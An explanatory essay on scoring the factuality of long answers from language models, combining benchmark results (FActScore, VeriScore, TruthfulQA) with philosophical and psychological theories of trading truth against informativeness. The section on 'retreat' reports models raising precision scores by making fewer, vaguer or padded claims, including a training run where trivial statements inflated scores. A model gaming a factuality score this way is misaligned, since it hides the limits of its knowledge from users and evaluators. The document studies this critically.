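# Rewarding informative truth over safe vagueness in long answers from language models

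## What a factuality score rewards

A large language model is a program that has learned to write from vast amounts of text. People use these models, through ChatGPT and similar services, to look up illnesses, laws and biographies, but the models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Developers and researchers therefore estimate a model's factuality, which is how much of what it writes is true. This is fairly easy when the right answer is a name or a date, but harder for a long-form answer, which runs to a paragraph or more and makes many factual claims. The usual score for such an answer is the share of its claims that are found to be true. A model can raise that share by getting more things right, but also by saying less or by making only claims that could hardly be false.

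### Checking an answer claim by claim

Grading a long answer as simply right or wrong doesn't work, because most long answers are a mixture of both. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. An all-or-nothing rule gives zero to both a text that is two-thirds right and one that is a tenth right.

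Their remedy, which later tests have kept, was to grade the pieces. One sentence from their data shows how. Asked for a biography of the entertainer Ylona Garcia, a model wrote that she had appeared in various television shows, and it named three of them. The graders broke the sentence into atomic claims, short standalone statements that each carry one piece of information, and gave each a verdict:

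| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in various television shows | supported |
| Garcia has been in *ASAP* | supported |
| The name *ASAP* is short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party" | supported |
| *ASAP* is a television show | supported |
| Garcia has been in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | not supported |
| That programme is a television show | irrelevant |
| Garcia has been in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | not supported |
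| That programme is a television show | irrelevant |

Scoring starts by splitting the answer into a list of claims. In 2023, a model drafted the list and people corrected it. Today a language model often makes the list alone, and it can do this well. Two researchers read 410 model-written claims for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). One claim misstated the answer it came from, 13 made no sense out of context, and the model had missed three other claims.

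The next step is to search for evidence. Min and colleagues searched English Wikipedia, while newer tools search the web. In SAFE, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model sends out search queries for each claim. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used it in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* to compare each claim with ten search results.

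Next, a human or machine judge compares each claim with the evidence. For the sentence about Garcia, the judges found support for four claims and none for two. They called the other two irrelevant, because whether a programme is a television show hardly matters to her biography if she was never in it. The last step is to combine the verdicts. FActScore divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims, including irrelevant ones, so this sentence scores 4/8, or 0.50.

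A supported claim is an atomic claim for which the checker finds adequate evidence, and it counts as true in the scores. But a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it. Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Evidence is probably hardest to find for obscure details, so true claims are likely to be rejected more often in specific answers than in vague ones.

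The Garcia sentence would have scored 1.00 if the model had stopped after "various television shows". A model can therefore raise its score by being vague, which is the central problem in this subject. Also, two of the sentence's four supported claims are about the programme *ASAP*, not about Garcia.

### Precision, coverage, content and abstention

FActScore measures precision, the fraction of an answer's claims that are supported. If the checker finds support for *S* of an answer's *T* claims, precision is *S*/*T*.

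Coverage, also called recall, is how much an answer includes of what it should. Estimating it requires deciding what belongs in a good answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a list of reference facts from documents retrieved for the question, then measures how well the answer covers the list. Min and colleagues give an example of how far precision and coverage can diverge. A model's short biography of Mary I of England is accurate about her parents and her exclusion from the succession, but never explains how she was restored to it and became queen. They also conceded that a model may gain precision by declining to answer often or by stating fewer facts.

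A claim's content is measured by how many possibilities it rules out. "Born in London" rules out every birthplace but one, while "born in England" leaves many towns open. "Born in England" is the coarser claim, meaning that it is less specific and follows from the more specific one. It is true whenever "born in London" is true, and also if the town was really Leeds, so it is always at least as probable. Precision counts each as one claim, so a model scored only on precision gains nothing by writing "London". Philosophers have proposed exact measures of content, but for now a scale from 0, for a claim that rules out nothing, to 1 is enough. Content is also different from coverage. The exact weight of someone's left shoe has high content, but a good biography doesn't need it.

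Abstention means declining to answer, or leaving out a claim, because of doubt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts replies to simple questions into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and holds that errors are worse than abstentions. How a score treats abstention can affect the result more than what the model has learned. FActScore leaves prompts that a model declines out of its average, while Amatya and colleagues gave zero precision to any answer without claims. One model they tested was trained with FAITH, a method meant to fit answers to an estimate of what the model knows. On a set of general factual requests, this model often produced nothing that VeriScore could check, and its precision was 0.101. When they excluded those answers, its precision was 0.781, higher than the 0.618 for the same model without FAITH training.

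### Three answers to one request

Suppose a user asks for a biography of Helen Marsh, an invented marine biologist, and receives three different replies.

Answer A is detailed. Its many claims include that Marsh was born in London, wrote her doctorate on the breeding of eels, and led a survey of the Thames estuary in 1956. The last claim is false, because she was an assistant on that survey. Answer B is just as long but vague throughout. It states that Marsh had teachers who influenced her, that her work concerned living things, and that she faced challenges. Answer C is minimal, with five facts, including that Marsh was a marine biologist and that she was born in England.

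| | Claims | True | Precision | Average content per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (detailed) | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Answer B (vague) | 40 | 39 | 0.975 | 0.02 |
| Answer C (minimal) | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Precision ranks these answers in nearly the reverse order of their usefulness to someone who wants to know about Marsh. A reader of Answer A learns 32 true things, most of them specific, but also picks up eight errors without knowing which they are. Where a mistake could do harm, as in a medical or legal matter, five safe facts may be better. Answer B would serve few readers, if any.

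Companies that build models sometimes report more than one figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one. The second figure is stricter but has the same bias, since Answers A and B both fail it and Answer C passes. The number of correct claims per response, which OpenAI published beside the error rates of its GPT-5 models in 2025, is more useful. In ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, gpt-5-main got 9.6% of its claims wrong, against 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, but it also made fewer correct claims, 5.9 per response against 6.8. The lost claims may have been padding, but the error rate alone would not have shown the drop.

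### Three forms of retreat

A model retreats when it makes fewer, vaguer or more trivial claims because the score favours them. The model need not intend to deceive, because training on a score makes whatever raises it more common in the model's answers. An honest statement of doubt, such as "I am not sure whether Marsh was born in London or Leeds", shows the reader where the model's knowledge ends, whereas a retreat conceals this.

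Answer C makes **fewer claims**. The FAITH-trained model is again a real example. Among the six models that Amatya and colleagues compared on biographies, it had the highest precision, 0.374, with an average of 0.4 supported claims per answer. The untrained model had a precision of 0.351 with 12. The researchers attribute the brevity to training that pulled the model towards one-word answers.

Leaving something out can also be honest. A model may abstain from naming Marsh's birthplace because it has no good grounds for naming one. Or it may omit a birthplace it could have given correctly, because every further claim is a risk. The two biographies would be identical. If the model reliably names the town when asked directly, doubt is a poor explanation for the omission. Even so, nobody has a dependable way to establish what a model "knows", a difficulty Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) acknowledged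 in *TruthfulQA*.

**Vaguer claims.** Answer B makes as many claims as Answer A, but they contain less information. This too can be done honestly. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) instructs a model to rewrite a statement as a series of increasingly general ones, each implied by the one before, by generalising the part it is least confident about. A careful writer stops at the first version that the evidence supports well enough. "Born in England" is right if the records show only the country, but needlessly vague if they also show the town. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) argues for this stopping rule, and concedes that somebody could misuse the technique to make weak systems look trustworthy "through vagueness alone". It recommends publishing, alongside precision, how much specificity the answers have kept.

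A model can also raise its precision by keeping its risky claims and adding trivial or repeated ones. If Answer A added forty remarks such as "Marsh was a person" and "marine biologists study the sea", or repeated her profession forty times, it would have eight errors in eighty claims instead of eight in forty, and its precision would rise from 0.80 to 0.90. Training can produce something similar. In one run in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), general statements that were true but less relevant to the question inflated the model's precision.

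Doubt about where Marsh was born can justify omitting her birthplace or stating it less precisely, but it doesn't justify padding such as the claim that she was a person. Padding isn't necessarily a sign of retreat, though, because Amatya and colleagues' model produced some before any factuality training. Filtering out claims irrelevant to the request reduced that untrained model's supported claims from 12.0 to 10.6 per biography. An increase in padding as a model trains on the score would suggest retreat.

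### TruthfulQA and "No comment"

Lin and colleagues had encountered the problem in short answers two years before FActScore. They wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. "No comment", "I don't know" and true but irrelevant remarks all passed. They noted that a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so they separately scored informativeness, meaning whether an answer reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. They loosely compared truthfulness to precision and informativeness to recall.

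Lin and colleagues found that their best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%. Nearly two-thirds of its true answers were uninformative. For a human participant, the figures were 94% and 87%. Changing the prompt affected how often the model was truthful but had no significant effect on how often it was both truthful and informative, so most of the true answers gained with a better prompt were uninformative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model gave the false answer that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave the trivially true answer that you smash a mirror.

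Lin and colleagues had judges mark each answer as informative or not, which suits a one-sentence reply. With biographies, Answer A and Answer C would both count as informative. Lin and colleagues noted that their test did not cover long texts.

TruthfulQA has since become a standard test. Its makers meant models to write their own answers, but it is mostly used with a list of options to choose from. In 2025 they responded with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a version with one right and one wrong answer to each question. The strongest model they tried on it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level, and larger models, which had done worse than small ones in 2021, no longer did. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, then found that the right answers differ in style from the wrong ones. A simple classifier using six surface features, above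 all the number of negations, tells them apart with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the question. They released a subset of 476 of the 790 pairs in which those features barely help. Some researchers, including Amatya and colleagues, still let models answer the original questions freely and separately record the ones a model does not attempt. The two-option version needs no score for informativeness, because a model that picks an answer cannot reply "No comment", but for the same reason it cannot measure how often a model would avoid answering that way.

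## Philosophical accounts that value truth and content

A model that answers "No comment" to every question never states a falsehood. Philosophers have long known a similar puzzle about belief, since someone who aimed only to avoid false beliefs would be safest believing almost nothing. Since the 1960s, they have used formulas to work out when a more specific claim is worth a lower chance of being right.

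### Two aims, and a preference for boldness

In *The Will to Believe*, an address published in 1896, the American philosopher William James distinguished the rule to believe truth from the rule to avoid error. A person who believes everything gains every truth and every error, while one who believes nothing gains neither. James was replying to the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had argued that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. James compared this to a general telling soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody gets hurt. He thought the weight people give each rule reflects their temperament, above all how much they fear being fooled.

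James was mainly concerned with whether to believe something at all. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, was more concerned with how informative a claim is. He held that a statement is more informative the more it rules out, and pointed out that this also makes it less probable. For example, "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" is more informative than "it will rain on Friday", but less likely to be true. Popper concluded that scientists who want informative theories cannot also aim for probable ones. He thought they should prefer bold theories, which rule out a great deal, and then try hard to refute them.

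Popper values bold theories partly because tests will expose them if they are false. But someone who reads that Helen Marsh led a survey of the Thames estuary will probably believe it without checking. Popper's argument therefore supports specific claims more strongly when someone will check them.

### Levi's charge for open options

Neither James's two rules nor Popper's preference specifies how much probability to give up for a given gain in content. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a way to calculate this in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). We can illustrate his formula with an example from Dorst and Mandelkern's *Good Guesses* (2021). Latif has offers from four law schools, and we want to guess which he will choose. Among earlier applicants with the same offers, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. We know nothing else about him, so these are our probabilities.

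A guess may name one school or several. As Dorst and Mandelkern restate it, Levi's value for a guess *p* comes down to

value of *p* = P(*p*) − *q* · [*p*]/*n*

Here P(*p*) is the probability that the guess is true, *n* is the number of options (four), and [*p*] is the number of options that the guess leaves open. The guesser's boldness is *q*, which ranges from 0 to 1. On one reading of the formula, a true guess earns 1 point and a false guess earns 0, but either way the guesser loses *q*/*n* points for each option left open, so a bolder guesser loses more for the same vagueness.

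The probability of "Yale or Harvard" is the sum of the two schools' probabilities, so the value of the guess is (0.38 − *q*/4) + (0.30 − *q*/4). Each school contributes its own probability minus *q*/4, whatever else is in the guess. Including a school therefore raises the value exactly when its probability exceeds *q*/*n*.

With *q* at 0.4, the cutoff is 0.10 and the best guess includes all four schools. NYU drops out once *q* passes 0.48, and Stanford once it passes 0.80. At the maximum, *q* = 1, the cutoff is 0.25 and the best guess is "Yale or Harvard", with a value of 0.18, compared with 0.13 for "Yale" alone. Harvard would drop out only if *q* exceeded 1.2, so "Yale" alone is never the best guess here, however bold the guesser is.

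Keeping *q* at or below 1 ensures that the cutoff never rules out every option, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so at least one of the *n* options must have a probability of 1/*n* or more. If *q* were larger and the schools were evenly matched, every school could fall below the cutoff, and the rule would produce a contradictory guess that leaves no possibility open.

Levi's rule allows guesses that are probably wrong. In a race between a favourite with a 40% chance and four rivals with 15% each, a guesser with *q* = 1 names only the favourite. The rule doesn't allow "Yale" because Harvard is too close a rival. Dorst and Mandelkern think this is too strict. They find "Yale" a perfectly natural answer to the question about Latif, and "heads" a perfectly natural answer when somebody is about to toss a fair coin, but for any *q* below 1, Levi's rule keeps both heads and tails.

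### Multiplying probability by content

Dorst and Mandelkern replace Levi's subtraction with a multiplication:

value of *p* = P(*p*) · *J*^*Q*

*Q* is the content of the guess, measured as the share of options that it rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its *Q* is 0.75. *J* (for James) is the value that the guesser puts on content, and it can be any number from 1 up. A false guess is worth 0 whatever its content. The value of a true guess ranges from 1 if it rules out nothing to nearly *J* if it rules out nearly everything.

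Each school that a guesser drops raises *Q* by 0.25, which multiplies the value of a true guess by *J*^0.25 but lowers the probability that the guess is true. Dropping NYU is worthwhile if 0.88 · *J*^0.25 is greater than 1, so *J* must exceed (1/0.88)^4, or 1.67. Dropping Stanford as well is worthwhile if *J* exceeds (0.88/0.68)^4, or 2.80, and dropping Harvard too requires a *J* above (0.68/0.38)^4, or 10.25. The table compares the four guesses under Levi's formula at its boldest and under the new formula with three values of *J*.

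| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Levi, *q* = 1 | *J* = 2 | *J* = 5 | *J* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.50 | **0.18** | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.13 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A guesser can now reasonably name one, two, three or four schools, depending on *J*. But no value of *J* makes "Harvard" or "Yale or Stanford" the best guess, because swapping in a more probable school raises the probability without changing the content. A guess that includes one option must therefore include every more probable option, a principle that Dorst and Mandelkern call filtering and credit to the philosopher Ben Holguín. Filtering explains why "Yale, Stanford or NYU" would be a bizarre guess even though it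 is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard", at 70% against 68%.

Their second complaint about Levi concerns how his formula ranks guesses other than the best one. Suppose the question is "Will Latif go to Yale?", with two possible answers. Under Levi's formula "yes" is worth 0.38 − *q*/2, which is negative once *q* passes 0.76. "He will go to Yale and he won't" has no chance of being true but leaves no options open, so it's worth 0. A guesser bold enough to have *q* above 0.76 would therefore have to rank the contradiction above "yes". The contradiction never ranks first, because "no" is always worth at least 0.12, so the complaint matters only to someone who has to grade poor answers as well as find the best one. Under the multiplying formula a contradiction is worth 0 and every guess that might be true is worth more.

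Dorst and Mandelkern hope to use these rankings to explain a famous mistake. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who had campaigned for social justice, and asked which was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Dorst and Mandelkern propose that people rank the two statements as guesses, and the longer one has more content. Of the four combinations of teller or not and feminist or not, "bank teller" leaves two open and "feminist bank teller" leaves one. If 80% of bank tellers like Linda are feminists, the longer statement has the higher value whenever *J* exceeds 2.44.

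### Content depends on the question

The share of options an answer rules out depends on the question. If the question is where Latif will go, "Yale" rules out three of the four options. If the question is whether he will go to Yale, it rules out only one of two. "No" also rules out one of two, and it has a 62% probability of being true. So "Yale" can be the best guess about where he will go, even though "no" is always a better guess about whether he will go to Yale.

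Adding facts that don't bear on the question doesn't make a guess more informative. "Yale, and it's cold in London today" rules out the same law schools as "Yale" but is less likely to be true, so it is always the worse guess.

Dorst and Mandelkern also count options instead of measuring surprise. Most people would be more surprised to learn that Latif had chosen NYU than that he had chosen Yale, but either guess answers the question completely, so both have a *Q* of 0.75. They considered measuring content by how much a guess changes the listener's probabilities, but rejected this using the example of a bent coin. If everyone knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a guess about the next toss won't change anybody's probabilities. By that measure "tails" would be as good a guess as "heads", which it clearly isn't.

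### Coins, dice and golfers

The exact form of the content measure matters a great deal. In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper accepts the idea of trading probability against content but objects to how Dorst and Mandelkern carry it out.

For a fair coin, "heads" has a probability of 0.5 and rules out half the options, so its value is 0.5 · *J*^0.5. "Heads or tails" is worth 1. The two are equal when *J* is 4, so a guesser with that *J* is indifferent between a specific guess and an uninformative one. For a fair die, the same guesser values naming one number at (1/6) · 4^(5/6), or 0.53, and "some number from 1 to 6" at 1. The best guess is any set of four numbers, at 1.06. Skipper finds this odd because the guesser has no reason in either case to favour one outcome over another, so a person who is indifferent about the coin should be able to be indifferent about the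 die too.

Betting shows why. Suppose a bet on heads pays $2 and a bet on "heads or tails" pays $1. Both are worth $1 on average. With the die, a bet on one number could pay $6, a bet on two numbers $3, and so on down to $1 for all six. Every bet is again worth $1 on average. Cautious people will prefer the safe bets and reckless people the long shots, but a neutral person will be indifferent. Skipper wants a theory of guessing to allow that neutral attitude.

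In the other objection, Skipper argues that a comparison between two guesses should depend only on those guesses, not on how finely the alternatives are divided. In a golf example, Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning a tournament, Phil Mickelson has 1%, and the rest of the field shares the last 1%. If "the rest of the field" counts as one option, "Woods" beats "Woods or Mickelson" for any *J* above 1.03. But if each remaining player counts separately, every extra player shrinks the difference in content between the two guesses. With *J* at 5, "Woods or Mickelson" overtakes "Woods" once the field reaches 159 players, although neither man's chances have changed.

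Levi's formula passes one of these tests and fails the other. It allows for a neutral guesser, because when *q* = 1 and the options are equally likely, every guess has a value of 0, whether the options are two sides of a coin or six faces of a die. But his cutoff, *q*/*n*, falls as the number of options grows. With 101 golfers, it is below 1% even for the boldest guesser, so the guess again includes Mickelson.

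Skipper's own formula keeps the multiplication and changes the measure of content:

value of *p* = P(*p*) · *J*^log(*n*/*c*)

Here *c* is the number of options left open, the same quantity as [*p*] above, and the logarithm is natural. The effect of narrowing the field depends on the ratio by which a guess narrows it, not the share of the field it removes. Going from two golfers to one halves the options left open, so it multiplies the value by the same amount whether there are three players or three hundred. At the neutral value of *J*, which is *e* (about 2.72), the formula reduces to P(*p*) · *n*/*c*, and every guess is worth 1 when all options are equally likely.

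For Latif, the switch points become 1.56, 1.89 and 2.32. A neutral guesser says "Yale", and a slightly cautious one says "Yale or Harvard".

The new formula has a drawback. Suppose three horses have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%. Under Skipper's formula, naming the first two is not the best guess for any value of *J*, so a guesser who grows bolder goes straight from naming all three horses to naming only the favourite. If the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, naming the first two is the best guess for some values of *J*. The change comes when the second horse's chance is about 27.4%, which looks arbitrary. Skipper replies that the threshold follows from a formula with independent support, and that it is indeed odd to include one of two nearly equal horses and leave out the other. Dorst and Mandelkern had noticed the same oddity, but they think such guesses are permissible and that people tend to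 avoid them because nothing makes them stand out from the alternatives.

Dorst and Mandelkern disagree with Skipper about whether a guess should change when a less likely alternative is replaced by many very unlikely ones. Dorst and Mandelkern imagine replacing Stanford and NYU with 32 schools that have about a 1% chance each. They expect more people to then say "Yale or Harvard", since those two now stand out, and they count this prediction in favour of their theory. Skipper sees the appeal of this but argues against it with a golf example. A friend asks who will win a tournament in which Woods has a 50% chance, Mickelson 40% and Rory McIlroy 10%, and you say "Woods". McIlroy then hurts his knee and is replaced by a hundred amateurs with a 0.1% chance each. Skipper thinks it would be strange to change your answer to "Woods or Mickelson".

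### Doing without a weight

Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, avoid the dispute by dropping *J*. They allow any guess that no other guess beats on probability or content without losing on the other. Economists call such a set of options a Pareto front. Four law schools can be combined into fifteen guesses, and only four meet this condition: "Yale", "Yale or Harvard", "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", and all four schools. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula allows the same four guesses. Measuring content by shares or by logarithms gives the same result, because the guesses fall in the same order either way.

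The drawback is that the theory no longer identifies a single best guess, so "One of the four" is as permissible as "Yale". Linnemann and Azhar suggest looking at how steeply probability falls as a guess becomes more specific. For Latif, dropping NYU lowers the probability by 12 percentage points, dropping Stanford by another 20 and dropping Harvard by another 30. Somebody might decide that the last drop is too large, but the standard for "too large" has to come from outside the theory, for example from profit or the guesser's happiness.

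More usefully, they distinguish choosing a different guess from being in a better position to guess. A person asked how many piano tuners there are in Chicago might first guess "between 10 and 10,000". But suppose the person then reasons that the city has 3 million people in households of four, that one household in fifty has a piano, and that each piano needs tuning three times a year. That makes 45,000 tunings a year. If a tuner does three a day on 150 days a year, the city needs 100 tuners. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the person can now answer "between 10 and 1,000", which is much more specific but not much less likely to be true.

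Similarly, a language model that learns more about marine biologists can write more specific biographies of them at the same level of precision, while a model that only makes its claims vaguer gains no knowledge.

### How specific people want answers to be

The formulas are meant to describe reasonable guessing, and the support for them comes mostly from intuitions about examples. Psychologists have tested how people actually balance truth against content.

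Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. In the third, participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". They knew that the right number was 159, so only the wide estimate was correct, but 90% preferred the narrow one.

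To explain such choices, Yaniv and Foster proposed that people add up two penalties. The first is the distance between the truth and the middle of the interval, divided by the interval's width, so people judge an error against the precision the speaker claimed. If the truth is 159, the middle of "120 to 140" is off by about one and a half times the interval's width, while the middle of "130 to 132" is off by fourteen times the width, so the second estimate seems much worse. The second penalty is α · log(width), which grows with the width, and α is the weight on being specific. For the United Nations question, the formula favors the narrow estimate if α is above about 0.42.

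This result fits poorly with the philosophers' formulas. Dorst and Mandelkern, like Skipper, give a false guess a value of 0, so "50 to 300" should win easily. They deliberately leave aside truthlikeness, the idea that one false claim can be closer to the truth than another, but the participants evidently cared about it. A claim-by-claim factuality check also ignores truthlikeness, since it would mark "140 to 150" as unsupported and "50 to 300" as supported.

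People also adjust how specific they are when they answer questions themselves. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people each. The first group chose among coarser and finer scales, such as centuries or decades, and answered as if a friend had asked. The second gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer. The third gave a best guess with a margin of error.

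In the group that chose its own scale, 55% of the ranges contained the truth. Excluding the coarsest scale, which covered every possible answer, the rate stayed between 37% and 56% whichever scale people picked. If they had used the same scale for every question, the rate would have fallen from 67% on the second-coarsest scale to 5% on the finest. So people chose coarser scales when they knew less, and did so fairly well. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory also coarsened their answers to balance accuracy against informativeness.

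The group that was supposed to be 95% sure was right only 43% of the time, and its ranges were not significantly wider than the others'. To be right 95% of the time, the typical member would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. Yaniv and Foster think people are following the norms of conversation, in which a very wide range is unhelpful. They also point out that a listener can judge at once how informative an estimate is but usually finds out only later whether it was right, which gives speakers a reason to be too specific.

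The conflict between being informative and being safe is strongest for people who know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) argue that a person with enough knowledge can find an answer that is both, but that no such answer exists for someone who knows too little. Their participants could make their answers as coarse as they liked, yet they often gave answers more specific than their own confidence justified, especially when they knew little. When "don't know" was available, people could use it to escape the conflict. Without that option, people who know little tend to say too much rather than retreat into vagueness, and an easy way to abstain seems to help.

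### Guesses as summaries of what someone thinks

In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas have a different explanation for why people dislike vague answers. They think a guess is a compressed summary of all the speaker's probabilities. "One of the four schools" is a bad answer because it suggests that the four are equally likely.

In their model, a listener who hears a guess assumes that each option it mentions is γ times as probable as each option it leaves out. If γ is 2, a listener who hears "Yale or Harvard" gives those schools a probability of one third each, and Stanford and NYU one sixth each. The speaker's actual probabilities are 38%, 30%, 20% and 12%, so the listener's are fairly close. The model measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence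 is 0.015 for "Yale or Harvard", 0.031 for "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", 0.041 for "Yale" and 0.081 for all four schools. The best guess is the one with the smallest mismatch, in this case "Yale or Harvard", and the model identifies it without assigning any value to content as such.

Quillien and colleagues compared this model with trade-off models in four experiments. The first three tested Dorst and Mandelkern's formula by having participants think about which colour somebody would draw from an urn containing twelve balls in four colours. The fourth tested Yaniv and Foster's formula. The correlations in the table are between a model's predictions and the choices or judgements of the whole group.

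| Experiment | Task | People analysed | Compression model | Trade-off model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rate four ready-made guesses per urn, from 1 to 9 | 77 | best fit for 26 people | best fit for 13 people |
| 2 | Compose a guess for each of 13 urns | 64 | correlation 0.964; best fit for 15 people | correlation 0.929; best fit for 27 people |
| 3 | Work out from a guess which of two urns the speaker saw | 36 | correlation 0.79 | correlation 0.73 |
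| 4 | Choose the better of two estimates, knowing the truth | 98 | correlation 0.865; best fit for 15 people | correlation 0.915; best fit for 46 people |

Not everybody in the first experiment seemed to value content. For 38 of the 77 people, the best-fitting model rated a guess only by how probable it was. Many of them gave their highest ratings to guesses that named all four colours. Quillien and colleagues suspect that the rating task was unnatural, and that people fell back on probability because it was the only standard they had a word for. That may be right, but people who rate a language model's answers are doing a similar task.

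When participants composed their own guesses, few behaved that way. Naming all four colours was the most frequent guess only when the colours were equally common. The filtering principle held for 98% of their guesses, compared with an expected 41% for random guessing. This is the strongest support in these experiments for what the philosophers' theories have in common. It does not help much in choosing between the theories, since the compression model also implies filtering. The setup may also have encouraged short guesses, because each extra colour took another click. The researchers excluded 34 of the 98 people they recruited because they failed attention checks.

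One pattern does separate the models. When an urn held five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of the last, many people named one colour and many named three, but fewer named two, which would mean choosing between two equally common colours. Quillien and colleagues prove that Dorst and Mandelkern's formula can never produce such a dip, and they count this against the idea of a trade-off. But they did not test Skipper's formula, which can produce one. With *J* at 2, the best guesses naming one, two and three colours are worth 1.09, 1.08 and 1.12. So the dip is evidence against measuring content by the share of options ruled out, but not against the broader idea of a trade-off.

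The third experiment shows that listeners can recover some of what a speaker had in mind. Participants saw a guess and two urns and judged which urn the speaker had been looking at. Their average judgements correlated at 0.81 with predictions based on what people had said in the second experiment. The compression model did no better here than a model based on probability alone; both reached 0.79.

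The fourth experiment repeated the United Nations test with new questions. Participants saw 20 pairs of estimates and imagined that each pair came from two research assistants. For each pair, they learned the right answer and chose the better estimate. The United Nations by then had 193 members, and 76% of people preferred "165 to 185" to "40 to 300". In 18 of the 20 pairs, a clear majority preferred the estimate that both models predicted, and the other two pairs were close to even. A rule of preferring whichever estimate contained the truth matched the majority in only 70% of pairs.

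In Quillien and colleagues' model, a listener takes an interval as a sign of how unsure the speaker is, and a standard deviation of 0.74 times the interval's width best fit the data from this experiment. They conclude that a speaker who expected to be understood this way would choose an interval reaching about 0.67 standard deviations to either side of the middle, which in a normal distribution contains the truth about half the time. That is close to the 43% to 55% Yaniv and Foster found, even among people trying to be 95% sure. Others attribute these narrow ranges to cognitive limitations, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

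### Who decides how much content is worth

Someone has to choose the weight in every formula that has one. Dorst and Mandelkern say that *J* depends on the guesser's state of mind and can change from one question to the next. They leave open whether it is more like a preference or a prior opinion, and whether people can control it. They suggest that people lean towards a *J* that makes one guess stand out clearly from the rest. Quillien and colleagues added this idea to the model, but this did not improve the fit to their data, because it led to very short guesses.

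Dorst and Mandelkern say that *J* doesn't simply follow from the practical stakes. If someone threatens to punch you unless you guess the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you should name an exact number, such as 457, whatever you believe. The threat changes what you say without changing what you believe. A score used to train a language model acts like the threat because it rewards what the model writes. The score's designer therefore can't derive the right weight from a theory of belief and has to decide how much a more specific answer is worth to its readers.

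The designer would also have to list the options, and a long list affects the two formulas very differently. Suppose the question is where somebody was born, and the list has 100,000 towns, of which 1,000 are in England. Take *J* = 5 in Dorst and Mandelkern's formula and *J* = 2 in Skipper's. These settings give the same answer for Latif, "Yale or Harvard", but very different results here. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, "London" is a better guess than "England" only if someone born in England has more than a 98% chance of having been born in London, whereas a 1% chance is enough under Skipper's. A weight that gives sensible results on a question with four options may therefore be useless on one with thousands.

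The formulas also barely account for the harm a false claim can do. Skipper follows Dorst and Mandelkern in giving every false guess a value of 0, but admits that this assumption may be open to question, since a specific false guess might be better than a vague one. For someone who acts on the answer, the specific guess could just as easily be worse. A patient who reads the wrong dose of a medicine is in more danger than one who reads only that the dose varies, and a formula whose lowest possible value is 0 cannot score a wrong dose below a wrong birthplace.

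## Precision and a target number of true claims

Precision gives no weight to content. It amounts to setting *J* to 1 in Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, so that a claim's value is just its probability. The best-known repair keeps precision but also requires *K* true claims for full marks. Five safe sentences then no longer score well, but forty vague ones still do, and when an answer has fewer than *K* true claims, adding even a claim that is probably false can raise its score.

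### What happens to refusals

A model's overall FActScore is its average precision, *S*/*T*, over the prompts it answered. Min and colleagues paid people to grade biographies that three systems wrote about 183 people. One of the systems, PerplexityAI, could search the web. The last column below counts each refusal as 0 instead of leaving it out.

| System | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | FActScore | With refusals as 0 |
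|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 64.9% |

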